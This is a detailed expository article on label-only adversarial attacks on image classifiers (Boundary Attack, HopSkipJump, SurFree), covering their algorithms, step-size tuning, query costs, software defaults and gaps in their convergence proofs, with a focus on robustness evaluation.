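# Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and SurFree: how label-only attacks search for the smallest L2 perturbation

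## What can a decision-based attack see, and what does it minimise?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "tiger cat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them return a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a network that might correctly recognise a tiger cat but return "bus" after such a change.

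A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, searches for adversarial images when the attacker can read only the classifier's label. Brendel and his co-authors introduced the Boundary Attack, which they present as the first of this kind to work on deep networks and natural photographs. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) and *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) set out to reach equally small changes with far fewer queries. All three attacks seek the smallest change that alters the label, but they differ in how they choose the next direction to try. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) still uses this setting, assuming an attacker who sees only the top label and can make only a fixed number of queries.

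### Gradients, scores and labels

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. It computes one probability per class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The difficulty of an attack depends on how much of this computation the attacker can observe.

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels most raises the probability of a wrong class, and move the image in that direction. An attacker who sees only the probabilities (the scores) can estimate the gradient by nudging the pixels and measuring how the probabilities change. The label alone gives much less information. Almost everywhere in the space of images, a small nudge leaves the label unchanged, so a query, which submits one image and returns one label, reveals almost nothing. The exception is near the decision boundary,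 the surface that separates images with the original label from adversarial ones. Nudges in opposite directions there can produce different labels, so label-only attacks search close to the boundary.

An attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it with gradients, and hope the result fools the real target too. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) put these transfer attacks in a separate category in *Back in Black*, a survey of twenty attacks, whereas Chen and colleagues count them as a type of decision-based attack. The classification matters little here because the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and SurFree use no substitute.

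### The minimisation problem

Chen and colleagues write the task in a form that fits all three attacks. Let x be the original image and x′ a candidate. Define φ(x′) = 1 if x′ is adversarial and φ(x′) = −1 if it is not. The attacker wants to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to φ(x′) = 1,

where ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the L2 distance: take the difference at every pixel, square it, add up the squares, take the square root. Behind φ stands a smoother quantity S(x′), which for an attack that accepts any wrong label is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the original class. The boundary is the set of images where S equals zero, and the gradient of S on the boundary points along the normal, the direction perpendicular to it. The attacker never observes S, only its sign.

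In an untargeted attack, an image is adversarial if the classifier gives it any label other than the original one. In a targeted attack, the classifier must return a specific label that the attacker chose beforehand. Every image that meets the targeted condition also meets the untargeted one, so the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one, and usually much larger. An adversarial image in this sense need not be misclassified. For example, in an untargeted attack on a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a dog correctly labelled "dog" is adversarial, though its L2 distance from the original is very large.

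An untargeted attack can usually start from random noise, or from the original image blended with more and more noise until the label changes. In a targeted attack with many classes, noise will rarely get the chosen label, so the attacker starts from a real picture of the target class. Yuan and colleagues measured how much such a picture helps on ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes. They drew directions from the original image towards other pictures and searched along each for the target label. Directions derived from pictures of an unrelated class reached the target about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for directions derived from a picture of the target class. Their attack shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount, so these rates don't carry over to L2 attacks, which can start at the target picture itself.

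### From a distant image to the nearest boundary point

The attacker now has two images, the original and a distant adversarial one, and the label changes somewhere on the straight line between them. Binary search locates the change by querying the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends lie on different sides of the boundary, and repeating. Ten queries narrow the location to about a thousandth of the original segment. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, which may not be the closest to the original. HopSkipJump and SurFree both use this search, while the basic Boundary Attack approaches the boundary through many small accepted steps.

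Once at the boundary, the attacker cannot get closer by moving straight towards the original, because the next point on that line already has the original label. The only way to get closer is to move along the boundary to a nearer point. The attacker then repeats the process from there.

A two-dimensional example shows when sideways moves stop reducing the distance to the original. The original is at the origin, and the boundary is a vertical line three units to the right, with everything beyond it adversarial. An attacker who reaches the boundary at a height of four units is at distance 5 from the original. The boundary cuts through the circle of radius 5 around the original, and the boundary points inside that circle are closer than the current one. As the attacker slides down the line, the circle through the current point shrinks until, at height zero and distance 3, it only touches the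 boundary. No boundary point is then inside the circle, so none is closer. Because a radius meets a tangent at a right angle, the line from the original to the touching point runs along the boundary's normal. Maho and colleagues use this tangent circle to describe the optimum on a flat boundary.

Chen and colleagues measure progress by the cosine of the angle between the normal and the line from the original to the boundary point. In the drawing, this cosine starts at 3/5 and ends at 1. They show that it equals 1 exactly when the boundary point is stationary, meaning that no small move along the boundary changes the distance to first order.

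A stationary point, where the line from the original runs along the boundary's normal, need not be the closest point on the boundary. If the boundary is an ellipse centred on the original, the ends of both axes are stationary, but only the ends of the short axis are closest, and the ends of the long axis are farthest. An attack that keeps only improvements is unlikely to stop at the farthest points, but it cannot tell whether a local minimum is the global one. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in essentially two different minima. Their distances were similar, so the choice between them mattered little for that image, but this does not show that the same holds for others.

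### Image size and the meaning of a distance

In a two-dimensional drawing, there is only one line to slide along. A real image has one fewer sideways direction than it has pixel values, and colour images store three values per pixel. The number of directions therefore differs enormously between the three standard test collections. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs that researchers commonly rescale to 224 by 224 pixels.

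| Collection | Image size | Values per image | Typical change per value at L2 distance 1, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 784 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 0.66 |

The last column is the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values and multiplied by 255. Raw distances are not comparable across datasets, because a distance of 1 is a faint grey haze on a digit but changes each value in a photograph by less than one brightness step on average.

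Papers summarise the distances of many images in one figure, but they use different statistics. Chen and colleagues report the median distance, while Maho and colleagues report the mean, which is more sensitive to outliers. If five images end at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14, the median is 2, but the last image raises the mean to 4. Brendel and colleagues divide each image's squared L2 distance by its number of pixel values to get a mean squared error, then report the median over the images. Multiplying that median by the number of values and taking the square root gives the median L2 distance, so an error of 0.0001 corresponds to 0.28 on MNIST and 3.9 on ImageNet. This conversion works for medians because taking a square root does not change the order of the images, but it would give the wrong answer for a mean.

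Mahmood and Rathbun object to papers that report only the median, because it shows neither the average distortion nor the share of images that the classifier mislabels. The objection about the average is fair. The one about the share of mislabelled images applies less to the three attacks here, because they keep an adversarial image from the first step to the last, so every image with a valid starting point is mislabelled at some distance.

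An alternative measure is the success rate, the share of images for which the attack gets below a fixed distance threshold within its query budget. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy under attack is the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. For example, an attack with a 70% success rate reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 27%. The threshold is essential for interpreting the rate. Mahmood and Rathbun compare two score-based attacks on the same ImageNet network. The Square attack has a reported success rate of 92.2% and ZO-ADMM has 100%, but Square's rate includes only images within a set distance of the original, whereas ZO-ADMM's includes any mislabelled image.

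These figures mean little without the number of queries used to reach them. Maho and colleagues define the distance after k queries as the smallest distance among the adversarial images submitted so far. This distance never rises, so any label-only attack looks better the longer it runs. They object to plotting distance against iterations because one iteration may use a handful of queries or several hundred, and the plot then hides long stretches in which the attack uses queries without reducing the distance. For their own comparison, they gave every attack the same starting image, because a lucky start can save many queries.

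The number of queries also matters in practice. In a test on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million queries per image before the Boundary Attack converged, although far fewer were enough to make the change imperceptible. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take eleven hours and 1,000 take about half a minute, so an operator who watches for floods of near-identical images has much longer to notice the slower attack.

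### Why evaluators use attacks that see so little

Researchers who test their own classifier have the weights and could use gradients, which takes far less computation. In the test on ResNet-50, a gradient attack called DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. But gradients can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless, for instance too small, too noisy or pointed the wrong way. The defender may have done this unintentionally. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes the methods available at the time as gradient attacks that were fast but brittle, and score- or label-based attacks that were fairly reliable but slow.

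Defensive distillation is the textbook example of a defence that hides gradients. The defender trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one and then removes the softening, which pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. This cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the labels still changed at roughly the same places. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, the median squared error rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10, increases of about 8% and about 50% in L2 distance. They call the perturbations "fairly similar", which understates the difference on CIFAR-10, but the Boundary Attack still worked on both networks, where a simple gradient attack had failed outright.

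*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises anyone who proposes a defence to try at least one label-only attack. An attack with full access to the model should almost always find a smaller change than a label-only attack, on each image as well as on average. If the label-only attack finds the smaller change, the defence is probably masking the gradients. The paper also warns that the label-only attacks of the time failed against randomised classifiers, which can return different labels for the same image.

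Carlini and colleagues give one common definition of robustness as the mean or median, over images, of the smallest adversarial distance. An attack can only give an upper bound on this distance. If it finds an adversarial image at distance 2, the smallest distance for the original image is at most 2. Likewise, the median distance an attack finds over many images is an upper bound on the true median. If the attack fails to get below 2, a closer adversarial image may still exist, and a better attack or more queries might find it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial image exists within some radius.

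The gap between the distance an attack finds and the true minimum can be measured for small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification, an exhaustive logical search, to find the true minimum for a small MNIST network, and Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack came within 12% of it. This is encouraging for gradient attacks on small networks, but it does not transfer to a label-only attack on ImageNet with a thousand queries. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues still judged exact verification often intractable, even for networks of modest size.

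## How does the Boundary Attack move towards the original image?

The Boundary Attack is a random walk that begins at an adversarial image and drifts towards the original. At each step it proposes an image slightly closer to the original, queries the classifier, and moves there only if the new image is still adversarial.

### One step of the walk

Brendel and colleagues start a targeted run from a picture of the target class. For an untargeted run, they draw every pixel value uniformly at random and redraw the image until it is adversarial.

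Their ideal proposal would be as random as possible while meeting three conditions. Every pixel value stays in its permitted range, the change has length δ times the current distance to the original, and the new image is closer to the original by a fraction ε of that distance. Sampling exactly from this distribution is difficult, so they use an approximation. With d as the current distance, one step runs as follows:

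1. Draw a Gaussian random number for every pixel value, rescale this noise to length δd, add it to the current image, and clip any value that leaves the permitted range.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original. The image has now moved sideways, and its distance is unchanged.
3. Move the image straight towards the original by εd.
4. Query the classifier. If the image is adversarial, it becomes the new current image. Otherwise the walk stays where it was.

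Suppose the distance is 10 and both δ and ε are 0.01. The noise has length 0.1, and a perpendicular move of that length increases the distance to about 10.0005. The projection removes the extra 0.0005, and the inward move reduces the distance to 9.9. Each accepted step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so after n accepted steps the distance is 10 × 0.99ⁿ. Getting from 10 to 1 therefore takes about 230 steps even if every step is accepted.

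The noise needs little correction in step 2 because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given line. With N pixel values, a random step typically moves about 1/√N of its length along that line. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 0.26%.

The test in step 4 needs only a yes-or-no answer. Brendel and colleagues point out that the attacker can replace this test with any other criterion that some starting point meets, such as whether the original label has dropped out of the classifier's top five, or whether a speech recogniser's word error rate exceeds a set threshold.

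### How the attack sets its step sizes

Brendel and colleagues adjust both step sizes during the run, because short steps waste queries far from the boundary and long steps nearly always fail close to it. They took the idea from trust-region methods, which are optimisation procedures that lengthen their steps while a simple local approximation holds and shorten them when it fails.

The attack adjusts δ, the size of the sideways move, by treating the boundary as flat. If the current image lies on a flat boundary, a random sideways move is about equally likely to end on either side, so around half of the resulting images should be adversarial. To check this, the attack queries the image after the sideways move, before any inward move. It reduces δ if the adversarial share is much lower than half and increases δ if the share is near half or higher. This check takes extra queries, since a fully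 successful step needs one query for the sideways move and another for the inward move.

The share can be low even when the boundary is perfectly flat. At the boundary point closest to the original, the sphere around the original touches the boundary only at that point, so every sideways move along the sphere ends on the original's side, however small δ is.

The attack reduces the inward step ε when too few inward moves stay adversarial and increases it when too many do. Brendel and colleagues give no numerical limits for "too few" and "too many". A version in ARES, a separate library of attacks, enlarges the step when more than half of the recent attempts succeeded and shrinks it when fewer than a fifth did.

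The two-dimensional example, with the original at the origin and the boundary three units to the right, shows why ε has to shrink. With δ at 0.1, consider an image on the boundary at a height of four units, where its distance from the original is 5. A sideways move down the circle carries it well past the boundary, and it can then move inwards by about 11% of its distance before crossing back. At a height of half a unit, the same relative move leaves room for only about 1.1%, and at height zero it leaves none. Brendel and colleagues also observed in their runs that ε had to become smaller as the walk approached the original.

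They consider the attack converged when ε approaches zero. The current version of Foolbox, a Python library that contains the reference implementation, stops the attack when ε falls below 0.0000001. At that size, reducing the distance by another 1% would take about 100,000 accepted steps. A vanishing ε means the walk can no longer find improvements nearby, but a separate run may settle in a different minimum.

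### Why so many proposals fail

If each accepted step cut the distance by 1%, fewer than 700 steps would shrink it a thousandfold. Real runs take far more queries because most proposals near the boundary fail unless ε is tiny, and with a tiny ε each accepted step reduces the distance only slightly.

The flat-boundary model gives a rough idea of how small ε must be. Suppose the current image lies exactly on the boundary, and let θ be the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original to the current image. This angle is zero at the closest point. Among all the sideways directions, one leads most steeply into the adversarial region. Let u be the part of the random sideways direction that lies along it, as a fraction of the whole. For small steps, the proposal is adversarial if

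u > (ε/δ + δ/2) / tan θ.

The term ε/δ comes from the inward move, and δ/2 comes from the projection onto the sphere. The attacker cannot control u, which is positive half the time and has a typical size of 1/√N, or about 0.0026 for the photograph above.

With θ at 45 degrees and both step sizes at 0.01, u would have to exceed 1.005, which is impossible because u is a component of a unit vector. For a reasonable share of proposals to succeed, ε must be several hundred times smaller than δ. The problem is much milder in two dimensions, where one of the only two sideways directions is right. Real boundaries are not flat, and networks react more strongly to some directions than to others, so the formula gives only an order of magnitude for any particular network.

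A rejected proposal uses as many queries as an accepted one, but the attack makes almost no use of the result. The current image stays in place, and the next noise pattern comes from the same distribution as before. The rejection only affects the success rates, which measure how often proposals fail but not in which directions. On a flat boundary, when a sideways move fails, a small move the opposite way would probably have stayed adversarial, but the attack doesn't use this information. It also doesn't store the directions of successful moves, so a direction that has just worked is no more likely to be tried again.

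This makes the method simple, and it needs no model of the boundary's shape. Brendel and colleagues suggested improving it by learning a proposal distribution for a given classifier, or by making new proposals depend on which recent ones had succeeded and failed. Later variants bias the random draw towards more promising directions.

### What convergence costs

Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image across 20 images on ResNet-50. Each query is one forward pass, which computes the network's output for an image. The attack used no backward passes, which compute gradients, while Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack used about 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. They counted passes so that the comparison would not depend on how well each attack was programmed.

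If forward and backward passes count equally, the Boundary Attack needed 37.5 times as many. Backward passes usually take longer than forward ones, so the difference in computing time was probably smaller. An average over 20 images is also a rough estimate, and a single image could need many more or far fewer passes.

Most of the visible improvement comes long before convergence. In a targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat, keeping only changes that the network still labelled as a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, less than 1% of the average number needed to converge in the untargeted test, they judged that a person would clearly recognise a cat and see no trace of the dog. This is one example, not a measured average, but it fits how the attack works. The early steps are large because the walk is still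 far from the closest boundary point, and the later steps refine a change that people can barely see.

### How much tuning the attack needs

Brendel and colleagues write that the attack "requires close to no hyperparameter tuning", meaning that users rarely have to adjust its settings by hand. It has only two important settings, δ and ε, and it corrects both as it runs. A poor initial choice matters little over a million queries, because the attack has time to correct it, but it can matter a great deal over a few thousand.

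Researchers who later adapted the attack to budgets of up to 15,000 queries used an initial sideways step of 0.05 and an initial inward step of 0.002, instead of the original code's 0.01 for both. They found that more proposals succeeded and the attack got stuck less often.

The flat-boundary formula suggests why. Early in an attack, the current image may be a hundred times farther from the original than the closest boundary point is. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, if the current image lies on the class boundary, the original settings require u to be about 3.9 times its typical size, which happens about once in 20,000 proposals. The changed settings require only a quarter of the typical size, so about 40% of proposals succeed. But each accepted step then reduces the distance by only 0.2%, so getting from distance 10 to distance 1 takes about 1,150 accepted steps instead of 230.

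The same researchers also dropped the original method of adjusting the step sizes. They found that the success rates were so noisy at low query counts that the adjustments did harm. ARES, for example, specifies a window of 30 outcomes for the inward step. If the true success rate is 30%, an estimate from 30 independent outcomes has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so chance can easily push it towards one of the limits.

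Their replacement reduces both step sizes as consecutive failures accumulate and restores the original sizes after a success or 50 failures in a row. They reported that this worked well early on but wasted queries after about the first 10,000, because it returned to large steps too often. The original scheme suits long runs where the goal is the smallest possible distance, while theirs suits short runs where the goal is quick progress.

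### Defaults in current software

The widely used libraries have kept the original initial values. *Recent updates for foolbox* on PyPI, the main Python package index, lists version 3.3.4 from March 2024 as the newest. For the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another Python library of attacks and defences, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists version 1.20.1 from July 2025 as the latest. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documents an older interface with a different default run length.

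| Software | Initial δ and ε | Factor for changing a step size | Default maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, current | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.5 | 25,000 steps |
| Foolbox, older interface | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.5 | 5,000 iterations with up to 25 directions each |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.667 | 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trials of 20 samples each |

The factors 1.5 and 0.667 are equivalent because they are inverses and the software either multiplies or divides by the factor. The default run lengths are very different. The older Foolbox interface allows up to 125,000 directions. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 5,000 full iterations use at least 100,000 samples, and 2.5 million if every iteration uses all its trials. Current Foolbox stops after 25,000 steps, about 2% of the queries that Brendel and colleagues counted on ResNet-50, so its default run may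 end well before convergence. A distance labelled "Boundary Attack, default settings" is therefore hard to interpret without the library, its version and the number of queries.

Other defaults also affect the result. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs a targeted attack by default, which usually gives larger distances than an untargeted one. It also sets its minimum-perturbation threshold to zero, which effectively disables that stopping rule. Foolbox blends the original with noise in up to 1,000 small increments until the label changes, whereas the paper starts from pure noise. Blending gives a closer starting point but can use up much of a small query budget.

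Foolbox's documentation also lists differences from the original program: the current version no longer uses 64-bit numbers internally, it omits an extra convergence check, and images processed together can influence each other slightly. The loss of precision matters most at the end of a run. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. At distance 1 from an ImageNet photograph, an inward step with ε at the stopping threshold would change a typical pixel value by less than a hundredth of that gap, so rounding would erase most of the move.

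Independent implementations can depart much further from the algorithm. The code in ARES defines windows for recent successes and failures but never records anything in them, so its step sizes never change. Each sideways move is half the current distance. By default, each inward step is 1% of that distance and the attack stops after 20 iterations. Apart from the effect of clipping, even 20 successes in a row would reduce the distance by only 18%. An evaluator who ran this version with its defaults could conclude that a classifier is robust when the attack had barely started.

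## How does HopSkipJump obtain a direction from labels alone?

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, keeps the directions of both failed and successful moves, while the Boundary Attack discards a failed move entirely. HopSkipJump queries many tiny random perturbations around a boundary point, notes which ones change the label, and averages them to estimate the boundary's normal. It then makes one large move in that direction. An earlier preprint called the method Boundary Attack++, so older comparisons may use that name.

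### One update

Let x be the original image, d the number of values in it, and z₀ an adversarial starting image. As before, φ is +1 for an adversarial image and −1 for any other. Update number t runs as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the adversarial image zₜ₋₁ and the original. Stop when the remaining interval is no longer than d^(−3/2) of the whole line, and keep its adversarial end, xₜ.
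2. Draw Bₜ = 100√t random directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1. Query the images xₜ + δu, where the perturbation size δ is the distance from zₜ₋₁ to the original divided by d.
3. Average the directions, weighting each by its label, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the estimated normal, vₜ.
4. Set the step length ξ to ‖xₜ − x‖₂ / √t and query xₜ + ξvₜ. If the image is not adversarial, halve ξ and try again. The first adversarial image becomes zₜ.

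The next update starts with a binary search from zₜ back towards the original, and another binary search follows the final update. In this section δ is a length in image space, whereas in the Boundary Attack it was a fraction of the current distance.

The halving in step 4 eventually ends if the classifier always gives the same label for the same image. Since xₜ is adversarial, a short enough step from it stays adversarial even if the estimated direction is poor. But such a step makes almost no progress, and each halving uses one query.

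Step 2 uses most of the queries, and they do not depend on each other, so the classifier can process them as a batch. Chen and colleagues note that this also saves computing time compared with the Boundary Attack, where each proposal depends on the outcome of the previous one.

### Why a step away from the original helps

Step 4 usually increases the distance to the original. The reduction comes from the binary search that follows, which approaches the boundary along a different line.

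In the earlier two-dimensional example, the boundary is three units to the right of the original, and the attacker is on the boundary at a height of four units, so its distance from the original is 5. Suppose the attacker knows the exact direction of the normal, which points right. The first step is as long as the current distance, so it ends eight units to the right of the original at the same height. The straight line from there to the original crosses the boundary at a height of 1.5, where the distance is 3.35. Further updates reduce the distance to 3.11, 3.05 and 3.02, close to the minimum of 3.

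A poor direction can leave the distance unchanged or even increase it. If the attacker steps directly away from the original, the search leads back to the same boundary point. If the estimate is 70 degrees off the normal, towards the top of the drawing, the full first step still ends at an adversarial image, but the search then finds a boundary point at distance 6.3. After the step, the algorithm checks only the label, not whether the distance fell, and it returns the last boundary point. An evaluator who wants the smallest perturbation therefore has to store the closest adversarial image found during the run.

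The drawing also shows why later updates need better estimates. As the attacker approaches the closest point, the line from the original becomes nearly parallel to the normal, so an estimate has to be very close to the normal to give any improvement. Chen and colleagues increase the batch size in proportion to √t so that the random error of the estimate falls as the attack proceeds.

The step length also falls with √t. On a curved boundary, a long step can leave the region where the estimated normal is useful. Chen and colleagues compared several rules on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. Dividing the distance by √t gave the best results, while dividing it by t or not at all was slightly slower. Fixed lengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 performed worse. A grid search over many step lengths used extra queries at the start but eventually improved at a similar rate.

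### Turning labels into a direction

The basic estimate is

g = (1/B) × Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) u_b,

where the sum runs over the B random directions. A direction that leads to an adversarial image enters with a plus sign. A direction that leads back to the original label enters with a minus sign, so it counts as evidence for the opposite direction.

In a two-dimensional example with four queries, the boundary is again vertical, with the adversarial side to the right, and the directions are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first two give +1 and the last two give −1. Reversing the last two makes all four point right, and their average is (0.7, −0.3), about 23 degrees from the true normal. As the batch grows, the random vertical parts tend to cancel, while the horizontal parts always add up because they all point right.

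An image has far more sideways directions in which random error can accumulate, so a batch of a few hundred gives a much rougher direction on a photograph than on a digit. But the estimate does not favour any wrong direction as long as the perturbations are small enough. Chen and colleagues prove this for a point exactly on the boundary, assuming that the gradient of S changes at a limited rate nearby. S is the hidden score whose sign determines the label. Their bound on the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is

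cosine ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L is the limit on how fast the gradient changes and ‖∇S‖ is the gradient's length at the boundary point. As δ approaches zero, the cosine approaches 1.

The proof divides the random directions into three groups. Directions with a large enough component along the gradient give +1, and those with a large enough component against it give −1. The remaining directions form a band nearly parallel to the boundary, where the curvature can make the label either +1 or −1. This band gets thinner as δ shrinks, and the bias disappears with it. The theorem describes the average over infinitely many batches, so it does not limit the error of any one batch.

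### Subtracting the mean label

The binary search keeps the adversarial end of the interval, so xₜ is always slightly inside the adversarial region, and more than half of the perturbations tend to give +1. The simple average then contains a lot of noise unrelated to the boundary.

Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the mean label φ̄ from every label:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ (φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

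Suppose 90 of 100 perturbations are adversarial. Subtracting the mean label, 0.8, gives each adversarial direction a weight of 0.2 and each of the other ten a weight of −1.8. Each group then has a total weight of 18 in absolute value. Each rare label gets more weight because the attacker learns more from it about where the boundary is. The attack rescales the result to length 1, so dividing by B − 1 instead of B has no effect.

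This correction lowers the variance when the mean label's distance from zero exceeds a threshold on the order of 1/√B, according to the third theorem in the HopSkipJump paper. For a batch of 100, the correction helps once the labels are split more unevenly than about 55 to 45. A direct calculation shows that in a large batch, the correction removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the square of the mean label, or about 64% for a split of 90 to 10.

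For the same split, the formula printed in the theorem gives a reduction of more than 100%, which is impossible. The theorem uses the mean label, while the proof uses half that value, the share of adversarial labels minus one half. With the proof's value, the formula gives about 61%, close to the direct calculation, so the qualitative result still holds.

### How close to the boundary, and how small a perturbation?

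The perturbation size and the search threshold have to match. Only the part of a perturbation along the normal can move an image across the boundary, and for a random direction this part is typically 1/√d of the perturbation's length. If D is the distance from zₜ₋₁ to the original, a perturbation of length D/d therefore moves the image about D × d^(−3/2) along the normal. The search threshold of d^(−3/2) leaves the image at most this far from the boundary.

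On a flat boundary, at least about 16% of the perturbations therefore still cross to the original's side, even when the search stops as far away as the threshold allows. If xₜ were ten times farther from the boundary, practically none would cross, so all the labels would be +1 and we could learn nothing about the normal from the batch.

| Collection | Values per image (d) | Perturbation size as a share of the distance | Search threshold as a share of the line | Queries per binary search |
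|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.13% | 1 / 22,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.033% | 1 / 170,000 | 18 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.00066% | 1 / 58 million | 26 |

The strict threshold requires few extra queries because each query halves the interval that contains the boundary. An ImageNet photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, but the search takes only 11 more queries. On ImageNet, the first ten queries locate the boundary precisely enough to report a distance, and the other 16 mainly add precision for the next direction estimate.

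Setting δ to D/d also removes the dimension from the bound on the bias. Since δ × d equals D, the bound becomes 1 − 9L²D² / (8‖∇S‖²). The bound can still be useless if the boundary curves strongly or the attacker is far from the original.

Chen and colleagues tested the perturbation size on the same CIFAR-10 network after 10 to 60 updates. Their proposed size gave estimates with a higher average cosine similarity to the true gradient than sizes 10 and 100 times smaller or larger. Subtracting the mean label improved the estimates further, especially when a badly chosen perturbation size made the labels uneven. However, with the stated threshold, the proposed size in this test is 10D/d, or 0.33% of the distance on CIFAR-10, while the algorithm specifies D/d. The experiment therefore supports a larger perturbation than the one in the algorithm.

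Very small perturbations can also be lost to rounding. At distance 10 from an ImageNet photograph, the formula changes a typical value by about 0.00000017, roughly three times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. At distance 1, the change is less than half that gap, so rounding would erase most of the perturbation in bright pixels. A small δ is better in theory, where pixel values are exact, but a program may need a larger one.

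### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that a version of the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the line from the original is perpendicular to the boundary. This version uses the true gradient instead of the estimate from labels, and it lands exactly on the boundary after every step. The proof assumes a two-class classifier and a twice-differentiable S whose gradient changes at a limited rate. The gradient's magnitude must also stay above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary.

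Many image networks do not meet these conditions exactly. ResNet-50, for example, uses units whose output has a kink at zero, so its scores are not twice differentiable everywhere. With more than two classes, the boundary can also have corners where two wrong labels meet.

The step length in the theorem is the distance multiplied by t^(−q), and the proof holds only when q is strictly between 1/2 and 1. The algorithm uses q = 1/2, which is just outside that range. The error terms in the proof shrink like t^(−2q), so their sum is finite when q is above 1/2, but at 1/2 the terms shrink like 1/t and their sum grows without limit. Chen and colleagues present the √t rule as one that the theorem suggests, and the evidence for it is the experiment on CIFAR-10.

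The speed of convergence is also less certain than the theorem implies. One step of the proof infers from a finite sum that its terms eventually shrink faster than 1/t. This is true if the terms keep decreasing, but a sum can also be finite when an occasional term is much larger. The finite sum still establishes that the cosine between the normal and the line from the original comes arbitrarily close to 1 at some points in the run.

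None of the three theorems shows that the complete label-only attack converges. The convergence theorem leaves out the random error of the estimate, and the theorem about the estimate concerns its average at a single boundary point. Combining them would require a limit on how large the error can be if the updates are still to converge, which Chen and colleagues do not derive.

Even with a perfect gradient, the stationary point HopSkipJump reaches may not be the closest adversarial image. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack may get trapped in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. They leave finding better starting points to future work.

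The attack can still work on classifiers that violate the assumptions completely. Chen and colleagues built such a classifier for MNIST. It turns every pixel fully black or white, then classifies the result with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and it has no useful gradient. With the cut-off between black and white at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. Labels that vary at random, however, make it hard for the binary search to locate the boundary.

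### What 1,000 queries buy on ImageNet

For an ImageNet photograph, the first binary search takes 26 queries. Each update then takes one query for each perturbation in its batch, at least one for the step, and another 26 for the binary search back to the boundary. The query counts in the table are for runs where the first step length always works, and they exclude the queries needed to find a starting image.

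| Update | First step length as a share of the distance | Perturbations queried | Total queries after the batch | Total queries after the step and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 126 | 153 |
| 2 | 71% | 141 | 294 | 321 |
| 3 | 58% | 173 | 494 | 521 |
| 4 | 50% | 200 | 721 | 748 |
| 5 | 45% | 224 | 972 | 999 |

A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows five updates and leaves one query unused. The five batches use 838 queries, or 84% of the total. The budget also allows only five updates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because their shorter searches save fewer than 70 queries and the sixth batch alone needs 245.

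In practice, the fifth update may not finish within the budget. The attack uses another query each time it halves a step, and it can use many more to find a starting image by blending in noise, as Chen and colleagues did in their untargeted experiments.

The number of updates grows more slowly than the number of queries, because each batch is larger than the last. On the same assumptions, the attack completes 16 updates with 5,000 queries and 42 with 20,000. With 25,000 queries, the limit Chen and colleagues set in their main experiments, it completes 49 updates, and the last batch uses 700 queries.

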